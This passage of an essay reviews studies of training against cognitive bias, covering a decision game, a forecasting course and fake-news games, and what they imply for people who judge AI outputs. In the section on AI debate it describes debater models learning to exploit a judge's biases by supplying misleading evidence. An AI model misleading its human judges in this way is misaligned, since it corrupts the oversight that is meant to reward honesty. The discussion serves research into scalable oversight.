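The game reduced bias more than the video in both experiments, although its advantage in the second was no longer statistically significant at 12 weeks. Confirmation bias among players fell by 1.09 standard deviations at first, but after eight weeks it was 0.58 below its starting level. The anchoring figures are unreliable because people's answers to the anchoring questions were inconsistent with each other.

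Players also improved on types of problem they had not practised. The confirmation bias test contained six types, and the game taught only three. Immediately after the game, bias fell by almost 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and the untaught types. This suggests that players learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles, although all six types were still written questions in a test of bias.

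On the attribution questions, the scoring can't show whether training corrected a bias or replaced it with the opposite one. People scored as biased when they explained behaviour by character, so someone who left the training determined to blame circumstances every time would get a perfect score. The managers in Latham and colleagues' study who overcorrected for first impressions would have appeared unbiased on a scale like this.

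### Practice and explanation

The video taught people more about biases than the game did. In the first experiment, participants also took a test of whether they could recognise each bias from a description. The video group's average score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and the game group's from 36 to 59. Yet the game group gave fewer biased answers, so being able to name a bias evidently does not ensure that people avoid it.

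Practice with personal feedback might work better than explanation for at least two reasons. First, people tend to think they are less biased than others, so viewers of a video can accept everything in it and still assume it applies to someone else, whereas players have just seen their own mistakes. Second, viewers who know a rule may still not realise when a new problem calls for it. Players may get better at noticing this because they practise the same rule on problems that look different.

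Besides giving feedback, the game was longer and probably more engaging than the video, and it taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out, so the comparison does not show that feedback made the difference. Length is the least likely explanation, because half of the players in the first experiment played only the first level, and the reduction in their bias was not significantly smaller than for people who played all three.

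Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, had some participants watch another person play the game live on their own screens. The watchers made no decisions and saw feedback only on the player's mistakes. Their bias fell more than that of a control group who took the same tests with only a five-minute break between them. At least part of the game's benefit therefore does not depend on feedback about oneself.

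The 2015 experiments had no such control group, and practice alone can reduce bias somewhat. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, they were less biased than right after the video. They improved less than participants who played games, but some of the reductions in the table above probably came from practice with the tests.

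Korteling and colleagues found eight studies that compared games with other training methods, and games generally did better. But in the second experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, no game had an advantage after 12 weeks over a video on the same biases. In a study by Lee and colleagues, a game alone did no better than a slideshow lecture, and the two together worked best.

### A test that students did not expect

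People who answer questions right after a course on bias know that the questions are about bias. Daniel Kahneman, who helped found research on cognitive biases, doubted that such training would help in ordinary life, where nothing reminds people to use it. Evaluators are in a similar position when they work through a long queue of answers a few weeks after a course.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the first game without such reminders. The business school HEC Paris offered the game to graduate students as free training in managerial decisions. One of their ordinary courses also required them to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Some students happened to play before the case, and others had signed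 up to play after it. The analysis covered 290 students, 182 of whom played before the case.

In the case, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, the student runs a car racing team. The team can race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a certain loss. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, which alone show no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without failures. A student who already leans towards racing can stop at the first graph, but only one who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

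Racing was the inferior choice, and most students in both groups made it, 72.2% of the untrained and 58.8% of the trained. That is a relative reduction of 19%, which is also the figure in the journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The article as first published gave 29%. The absolute difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11, so the true effect could be anything from very small to large.

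Students picked their own training dates, so those who trained early might have been better decision-makers to begin with. They scored higher on a short test of whether people think twice about an answer that seems obvious, although the game itself might have caused that. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this test, grades and work experience, and when they compared only the 50 students who had played within a day before or after the case. Of those 50, half of the trained students raced, compared with 86% of the untrained. If differences between early and late volunteers explained the gap, it should have shrunk among students who played at nearly the same time. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have dealt with it better.

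### Less bias or more caution

The right answer in this case was also the cautious one. A student whom the game made less sure of everything might withdraw from the race without having read the graphs any better. In signal detection terms, the student's criterion would have shifted without any change in sensitivity. A test that contains only flawed answers has the same weakness.

Sellier and colleagues examined this possibility by looking at how confident students were in their decisions. Trained students were less confident, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for which option they chose. But confidence explained little of the effect of training. Trained students' odds of racing were 45% lower than untrained students' before adjusting for confidence and 41% lower after.

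This is weaker evidence than it appears, because confidence in a decision differs from willingness to take risks. A cautious person may be certain that withdrawing is right. The adjustment can rule out one form of caution, in which students withdraw because they feel unsure, but only as far as a single rating captures that feeling.

The students' written justifications provide a second kind of evidence. Two people who did not know which students had been trained counted the arguments for and against racing. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07) and about the same number against it (1.23 compared with 1.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance). When the researchers controlled for both counts, training no longer had a significant effect on the decision. They concluded that training had worked by reducing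 the one-sided search for reasons to race.

A cautious student would have written much the same thing, since someone who has decided to withdraw has little reason to list arguments for racing. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may have written their reasons to justify a decision they had already made. The argument counts predicted the decisions almost perfectly, as we would expect if the reasons came after the decision. If training had made students look harder for contrary evidence, they might also have paid more attention to temperature, the decisive clue, but the trained students discussed it no more than the others did.

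There is also some evidence that the game does more than make people cautious. Players in the 2015 experiments chose better ways of testing an idea, as in the problem about the cake, where caution about money or risk doesn't help. The trained business students also made the fundamental attribution error less often than untrained ones. So the game probably reduces some biases, but that may not be why fewer trained students raced.

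A second version of the case could separate the two explanations. Its story would favour withdrawing, but the two graphs together would show that the engine was safe. Suppose 72% of untrained students wrongly withdrew. If training only makes people cautious, more trained students would withdraw, perhaps 85%, and the extra mistakes would cancel out the improvement on the original case. If training makes people check the evidence against their first idea, the figure should fall towards 59%.

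In a later article, *Rewiring decision-making*, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) respond to the worry that training might make people overcorrect. They argue that the training helped, since trained students were more likely to choose the best option. The training did help in this case, but overcorrection would cause harm in cases where the bold option is right. Evaluators of AI outputs see both kinds of case, as forecasters do, because some answers that look right are right.

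### Experts and students

Developers often hire specialists to judge difficult answers, and might expect them to need less training against bias. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested analysts who estimate the chances of disasters such as floods, pandemics and wars. They recruited 71 analysts at a conference in an unnamed European country and compared them with 118 master's students in risk-related subjects. The 56 analysts who remained after exclusions made up more than half of those working on the country's national risk assessment.

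The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a scripted 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases and then worked through the racing case as a group, this time as a lesson in confirmation bias. Before and after the training, they answered questions on how to test a rule or find the cause of an outcome. Some questions concerned national risks such as nuclear safety, and others were unrelated to the analysts' work.

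Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students. The researchers had expected this only on questions about risk, because earlier studies suggested that expertise rarely helps outside a person's own field. But the analysts' advantage was about the same on the other questions. Training reduced bias by a similar amount in both groups, although the researchers had expected students to improve more.

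The difference between the analysts and the students does not show that experience as an analyst makes people less biased in general. The government had selected these analysts, and people who reason carefully may be more likely to enter the profession and to succeed in it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and work experience, but such adjustments are limited when the average analyst is 43 and nearly all the students are in their early twenties.

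The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the study did not measure whether the improvement lasted. After the training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and students to more than 45%.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, and their opinions were almost unrelated to their actual confirmation bias. People whose bias fell most during the training were no more likely than others to revise their opinion of themselves. A developer therefore cannot ask evaluators to find out which of them need a course or have benefited from one.

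### The average of many trials

These studies come from overlapping teams, and most used training designed for the same research programme. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of studies. It includes 54 randomised trials of training against cognitive biases in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials used for the main estimate, training reduced students' bias by g = 0.26 relative to control groups (95% CI 0.14 to 0.39).

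The measure g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the unit used above for rater training. A g of 0.26 means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students (56% to 65% across the interval), compared with 50% if training had no effect. A randomly chosen trained student would be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained one 57% of the time. The effect is about half the size of the average gain in accuracy that Roch and colleagues found for frame-of-reference training.

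It is also much smaller than the reductions of more than one standard deviation that Morewedge and colleagues measured immediately after the game. They compared people's scores with their own scores before training, so those reductions include any benefit from practice with the tests. The business case result is closer to the average. The difference between the trained and untrained students' choices is about 0.33 standard deviations by a standard conversion, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.6.

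Swaryandini and colleagues single out over-reliance on representativeness as hard to reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review by members of the team, adds that confirmation bias hardly improved. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. The article also reports that games worked better than lectures, which agrees with most of the direct comparisons.

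The findings on the stubborn biases are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. Of the six biases that Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce, representativeness fell the most, and confirmation bias also fell considerably. This may be because their games offered more practice than the typical course in the review, or because the name of each bias covers several different errors. In Lee and colleagues' study, for instance, training reduced three forms of over-reliance on representativeness but not the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. A team's choice of test questions can therefore make the same bias look easy or hard to correct.

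Even the modest average may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in its design or reporting, such as losing many participants before the final test, could have distorted its result. They also found some sign of publication bias, which usually inflates the average because studies that found no effect are less likely to be published.

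### How long the effect lasts and how far it spreads

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether the effects of such training last or carry over to real decisions. For retention, they required a test at least two weeks after the training. For transfer, people had to behave differently in a realistic situation unlike the training, without knowing they were being tested for bias. They found only 12 such studies. All 12 tested retention, and only the one with the business case also tested transfer.

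Most of the studies of games still found an effect after 8 or 12 weeks. In the business case, 57% of students who had trained up to 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and took this as a sign that the benefit lasted. But only 57 students had trained that long before the case. They chose to race 9 percentage points less often than untrained students, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so this result alone does not show that any benefit remained after six weeks.

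Korteling and colleagues doubt that the training transfers. They suspect that the game taught students a trick, looking for evidence against an idea whenever they have to test one, without changing the broader tendency to favour their own beliefs. They also call the effect marginal because only about 19% of students showed it. This misreads the figure, which is the relative fall in the share of students who raced and does not measure how many students used what they had learned.

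It is reasonable to suspect that the training teaches only a trick, but a trick might be enough for some purposes. Always looking for an error before approving an AI answer would be useful even if the rest of the evaluator's thinking didn't improve. The habit would help only with errors the evaluator can recognise, and only if it lasted through weeks of routine work.

Research since that review has added more evidence about immediate effects than about transfer. The study of risk analysts found improvement on questions unlike the racing case, but in the same session as the training. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an online course by Isler and colleagues with three questions, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation of the bias involved. The course improved people's scores on a different reasoning test, but it ended by telling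 them to think carefully during the next task, the kind of reminder that the business students did not get.

In 2024 Sellier and colleagues still described their result as a single field experiment that others needed to repeat in new settings. Swaryandini and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether the benefits extend beyond the classroom. Korteling and colleagues recommend following people for at least a year, but none of the studies they reviewed did so for longer than 12 weeks.

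## Short probability training for forecasters

A short course for forecasters has been tested for longer than the debiasing games, because researchers scored its participants' predictions over most of a year. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which also paid for the games, ran a tournament in predicting world events. Five university groups recruited volunteers to forecast events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The most accurate group, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its own forecasters.

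### The course

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers to one of two training modules or to no training, and to work alone or in an online team. Each module took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. Forecasters could return to it at any time during the year.

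The module called probability training gave this advice:

- Start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances.
- Average several estimates, for example from polls, models and expert panels.
- Use statistical models and past trends where they exist.
- Watch for common biases, such as overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

The other module, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and avoid predicting too much change. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project merged the two modules in the second year and added lessons on politics in the third, including how to work out who holds power and what they want. The course never took more than an hour.

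### Accuracy over four years

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.50. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

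Forecasters who use good methods can still do badly on a single question. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

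Over many questions, training helped. The table shows the average Brier scores that Chang and colleagues report for each year.

| Year | Training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Combined, with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

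On a yes-or-no question, a fall from 0.42 to 0.38 is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 54% to 56%. The gain is modest, but it appeared every year, and the training took each person less than an hour.

The table covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. In the first year, 152 untrained people did so, against 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. But Mellers and colleagues kept almost everyone in their analysis of the first two years and also found a clear gain from training. In their first-year results, probability training worked better than scenario training, whereas Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two.

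Trained forecasters stayed ahead from the start to the end of each season, which lasted about nine months. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that earlier courses in judging one's own confidence had a worse record. One included 22 hour-long test sessions, yet the effects faded over time and carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. However, the tournament does not show that one hour of training is enough for several years, since forecasters could reread the material and the project kept revising it.

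Some of the gain may have come from extra work. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. The untrained group took no alternative course, so the training may have helped partly by making people take the task more seriously. The effect of training remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

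### Calibration and resolution

Forecasters can lower their Brier scores by improving their calibration, so that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. They can also do so by improving their resolution, which means giving clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Calibration is a little like the criterion in signal detection theory, and resolution is a little like sensitivity. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution.

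The better calibration came with less overconfidence. Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts made over three years and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3% overall. Training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1%.

Advice about base rates may have been the most useful part of the course. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts they explained by comparison with similar events were more accurate than the others, while using the lessons on politics was not associated with better accuracy. The advice may not have caused the difference, because people who were already good forecasters may have been more likely to use base rates.

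### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) looks more closely at what the training changed. It divides the causes of forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise, and illustrates them with a game in which forecasters must give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, which is 25%.

A biased forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time gives two heads a 36% chance. A forecaster with partial information sees the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so these forecasts vary with the outcome. A noisy forecaster sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also says 50% or 0%, but these forecasts vary independently of the outcome.

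In the full model, a number Z* sums up everything relevant to an event, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. A second number, Z, is the forecaster's reading of the evidence. The three quantities are then:

bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z*)

information = cov(Z, Z*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*)

The covariance, cov, measures how closely Z and Z* vary together, and the variance, var, measures how much Z varies in total. Z* has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

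Researchers can't separate the three in a single forecast, but they can estimate them from many. Satopää and colleagues coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Bias therefore meant a general tendency to make change seem too likely or too unlikely. They compared forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, with these results:

| Source of improvement | Individuals: cut in Brier score | Individuals: share of gain | Teams: cut in Brier score | Teams: share of gain |
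|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 0.8% | 11% | 0.9% | 7% |
| More information | 0.0% | 0% | 1.3% | 11% |
| Less noise | 6.2% | 89% | 10.0% | 82% |

Both trained and untrained individuals overestimated the probability of change. Training barely reduced this bias, from 0.46 to 0.45, but it cut noise from 0.91 to 0.70. By the model's estimate, eliminating bias alone would have improved untrained individuals' forecasts by 33%, and training achieved less than one percentage point of that. Teamwork reduced bias more, which lowered the Brier score by 4–6%. The project had told team members to question one another's views.

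### What this means for debiasing

The designers intended the course to remove biases, and Satopää and colleagues, two of whom helped design it, acknowledge that the result surprised them. The result is evidence against the simplest account of debiasing, in which people who learn about a bias stop showing it. These forecasters had learned to start from base rates but still overestimated the probability of change.

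Satopää and colleagues suggest that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. For example, 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1. Starting from a base rate may also have kept forecasts steadier. The researchers warn that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

Under the model's narrow definition of bias, however, overconfidence counts as noise. Suppose a forecaster says 10% and 90% equally often for events that each have a 50% chance. Every forecast is too extreme, but the average is correct, so the measured bias is zero. The fall in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues measured may therefore be partly the same change as the fall in noise.

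A cue bias can also count as noise. Suppose an evaluator rates confident answers too high and hedged ones too low, and tone is unrelated to quality. If these errors cancel out, the average rating is right and all the variation due to tone counts as noise, even if every evaluator shares the bias. So although the training barely affected forecasters' general lean towards predicting change, it may have reduced errors caused by particular misleading cues.

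A researcher who measured only resolution, or d′, could also mistake lower noise for greater knowledge. In the estimates for individuals, the correlation between Z and Z* rises from 0.30 to 0.33 with training, although information stays at 0.34. The trained forecasters knew no more than the others, but their forecasts contained less irrelevant variation.

Developers can reduce much of this noise without training anyone, by averaging several ratings of each answer. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer who already averages ratings may therefore gain less from such a course than one who relies on single ratings.

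### From superforecasters to superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use the tournament as a model for research on debate between AI models before a human judge. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), developers would reward the models based on the judge's verdicts, hoping to teach them honesty. This works only if honest arguments tend to win, which depends on the judge.

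After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They stayed well ahead of everyone else in the second year. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way, and then be confident that debaters who learn to persuade them will be honest.

The tournament results suggest that selection could do more than training. Satopää and colleagues estimated that superforecasters' Brier scores were about 47% lower than those of untrained individuals, compared with 7% lower for training alone. Selection does not explain the whole difference, because superforecasters also worked with one another and put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

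Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have thought of, and an honest debater can point out which facts to check and which biases to set aside. But a judge with too much confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and ignore arguments against it, so the debaters learn to supply more misleading evidence. Irving and Askell therefore suggest that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate corrects a judge's weaknesses and below which it makes them worse. They call this only an intuition. The threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many.

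If there is such a threshold, the average gain from a course is a poor measure of its value. An improvement of 10% might lift a judge over the threshold or leave the judge well below it. Judges also may not need to be free of bias. Irving and Askell suggest that a biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias could still produce unbiased debates. Trainers could try to teach that willingness directly.

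The design of the debate matters too. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, one of whom was lying. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. A course on cognitive biases would probably not have helped. Irving and Askell solved the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

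### Missing answers and debaters who adapt

Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. The project showed its forecasters their Brier scores, and Mellers and colleagues believe that this feedback helped them, as it helps weather forecasters and bridge players. But developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can check. Irving and Askell note that if developers had the answers, they could train a model on them directly.

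Trained and untrained forecasters both received feedback, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference between them. This also means the experiments cannot show whether the benefit of training would have lasted without feedback. Trained forecasters were already ahead at the start of the first year, when few questions had closed, so at least some of the benefit probably does not depend on feedback.

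Without known answers, developers also struggle to find out how often a judge is wrong. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which considers judges who err on only a small fraction of questions. Irving replied that developers could partly estimate this fraction on questions where teams with more time and expertise give better answers. But these experts may share the judge's bias. For example, Irving mentions elsewhere that people like to be optimistic about new AI safety schemes, and that many organisations plan to have people oversee AI models that do safety research.

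World events also do not adapt to a forecaster's weaknesses. Serbia's progress towards membership did not depend on what would fool a volunteer, so base rates remained a useful guide. Debaters rewarded for winning can learn to look for exceptions to base rates. Suppose 95% of claims that cite a medical journal are true. A judge who relies on that figure will do well on ordinary claims, but a debater can win by choosing a claim from the other 5%.

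If a course for judges mainly reduced noise, as the forecasting course did, debaters could still exploit any bias the judges share.

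## Games that teach people to spot false news

The Good Judgment Project scored its forecasters on events that happened and events that did not, but psychologists who tested games against false news concentrated on the false items. They found that players trusted false headlines less after a game, and concluded that it had taught them to spot falsehoods. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that players had mainly become more suspicious of all news, including true news. Supporters of the games have since pooled many more experiments and reached the opposite conclusion.

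### The Bad News game

The best-known of these games, *Bad News*, is based on inoculation theory, which holds that, as with a vaccine, people who have seen weakened examples of misleading material and learned how it works will resist the real thing. The free browser game takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation, tries to gain followers without losing credibility, and earns a badge for using each of six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A similar five-minute game, *Go Viral!*, covers false claims about COVID-19.

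Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who developed *Bad News*, first tested it through a voluntary survey inside the game. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items hardly changed. The survey had no comparison group.

In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned about 200 people to play either *Bad News* or, as a control, *Tetris*. Everyone rated 18 false tweets and three true ones before and after playing. Trust in the false tweets fell by 0.60 standard deviations more among *Bad News* players, and the researchers concluded that the game makes people better at spotting misleading techniques. They did not report the ratings of the true tweets, and someone who called every tweet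 false would be right about 18 of the 21.

Maertens (2020) reports ratings of true items from another experiment, which compared *Bad News* with *Tetris*. Among 58 people who played *Bad News*, the average rating of true items fell from 5.71 to 5.30. Maertens considers this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and mentions a related study in which players' trust in true news rose.

### Receiver operating characteristic curves

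Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are easiest to calculate from yes-or-no verdicts, but the players gave ratings from 1 to 7. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a person separates two kinds of item at every threshold.

To draw the curve, a researcher picks a cutoff, such as 5, and calculates the share of true items and the share of false items that a person rated 5 or higher. These shares give one point on a graph, with false items on the horizontal axis and true items on the vertical. The researcher repeats this for every other cutoff and joins the points. Guessing produces a diagonal line. The better a person separates true from false, the further the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the person accepts every true item and no false ones.

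The table shows an invented player who rates 20 true and 20 false items, plays a game, and then rates every item one point lower.

| Items rated | True, before | False, before | True, after | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 or higher | 70% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 or higher | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 or higher | 100% | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| 2 or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

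The player's average rating of false items falls from 3.1 to 2.1, which would look like a success in a test that ignored the true items. But the same pairs of percentages appear before and after the game, one row lower the second time, so the two curves are identical. The player now gives lower ratings to true and false items alike and is no better at telling them apart.

Researchers summarise discrimination with the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that the person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For the invented player, it is 0.89 both times. Unlike d′, the area does not require evidence from the two kinds of item to be equally spread out.

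For response bias, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index called B″D. If H is the share of true items at or above a cutoff and F is the share of false items, then:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The index, B″D, runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to +1 for someone who believes nothing. At a cutoff of 4, the invented player goes from −0.59 to +0.59. Greater suspicion raises B″D but lowers c.

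### Results of the reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham considered 41 papers and kept the five that tested a game, collected ratings of both true and false items, and had raw data available. Supporters of the games wrote all five papers. The table shows the results for people who played *Bad News* or *Go Viral!*. An asterisk marks each statistically significant change.

| Experiment | People | Area under the curve | Suspicion (B″D) |
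|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first survey | 13,564 | 0.88 to 0.91* | −0.09 to 0.04* |
| *Bad News*, compared with *Tetris* | 96 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.24* |
| *Bad News*, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.21 to 0.36* |
| *Bad News*, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, long-term study, experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88 to 0.88 | −0.16 to 0.14* |
| *Bad News*, long-term study, experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.20* |
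| *Go Viral!*, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 to 0.90* | 0.03 to 0.13* |
| *Go Viral!*, second study | 151 | 0.86 to 0.89* | 0.05 to 0.21* |

Suspicion rose significantly in seven of the eight rows, but discrimination rose significantly in only three. One of those three gains, in the first *Go Viral!* study, was tiny. In the second *Go Viral!* study, the comparison group improved almost as much, from 0.84 to 0.86, without becoming significantly more suspicious.

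Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain in the first *Bad News* survey to its true items, which were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. Players had seen both stories widely reported and rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, so a general rise in suspicion was unlikely to lower those ratings. The survey's researchers had invented the false items, such as a claim that a salary dispute would delay the television series *Game of Thrones*. In the comparison with *Tetris*, the true items were as obscure as the false ones, for instance a report of low television ratings for the Super Bowl, and trust in both kinds fell.

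The reanalysis is better evidence that suspicion rose than that discrimination stayed the same. The area under the curve rose at least slightly in five of the six *Bad News* rows and fell in none. In the first four *Bad News* rows, each player rated only two or three true items, so a small real gain could easily have been missed. Some of the rise may have come from practice, since the area rose by 0.01 among the *Tetris* players in Basol and colleagues' experiment.

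### Tests with new data

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The teams randomly assigned 353 students to play *Bad News* or *Tetris* and measured their belief in eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Among *Bad News* players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true tweets by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, did not change significantly. The data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

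The replications clearly show that the game lowered belief in true tweets. They are less conclusive about whether it lowered belief in false tweets more. Graham and colleagues calculate that, if the game had affected only false tweets, the chance of detecting the difference would have been about 50%. One of the four teams did find that belief in false tweets fell significantly more.

Some of the suspicion may have come from the test itself. Three-quarters of the tweets were false, and even the *Tetris* players were slightly more suspicious the second time. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which *Bad News* raised trust in true items when half the test items were false, but not when most were false.

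They also found that players lost more trust in tweets they had initially believed than in tweets they had been unsure about, even when the tweets were true. This fits poorly with the explanation of the first survey, that strong belief protected the true items from suspicion. However, high ratings have more room to fall, and a student who believes an unfamiliar tweet has less reason to keep believing it than someone who has followed a story for months.

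The largest gain in discrimination came from a study in India by Iyengar and colleagues, in which 1,002 adults improved by 0.45 standard deviations after playing *Bad News*. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* and randomly varied which set came first. Discrimination fell by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The 95% margin of error is about 0.16, which rules out a gain as large as the original one but not a very small one.

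However, easier headlines do not fully explain the original gain. About half of Seabrooke and colleagues' participants saw the headlines in the same order as Iyengar and colleagues' participants, and they did not improve either. The two studies also recruited people differently, and the headlines were older by the time of the second study.

### The reply from the games' supporters

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside account of the dispute, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes their plot of the results, in which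 the curve for trained participants lies above the curve for untrained ones at every level of suspicion.

Their analysis pools more experiments than the earlier one, so it can detect smaller gains and depends less on any one set of headlines. If the games improve discrimination slightly, as most of the *Bad News* results in the table weakly suggest, a pooled analysis could establish this even though few of the individual experiments did.

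The two analyses also cover different kinds of training. Simchon and colleagues included short videos like the five on common manipulation techniques in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). The videos cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Simchon and colleagues also report the improvement for games.

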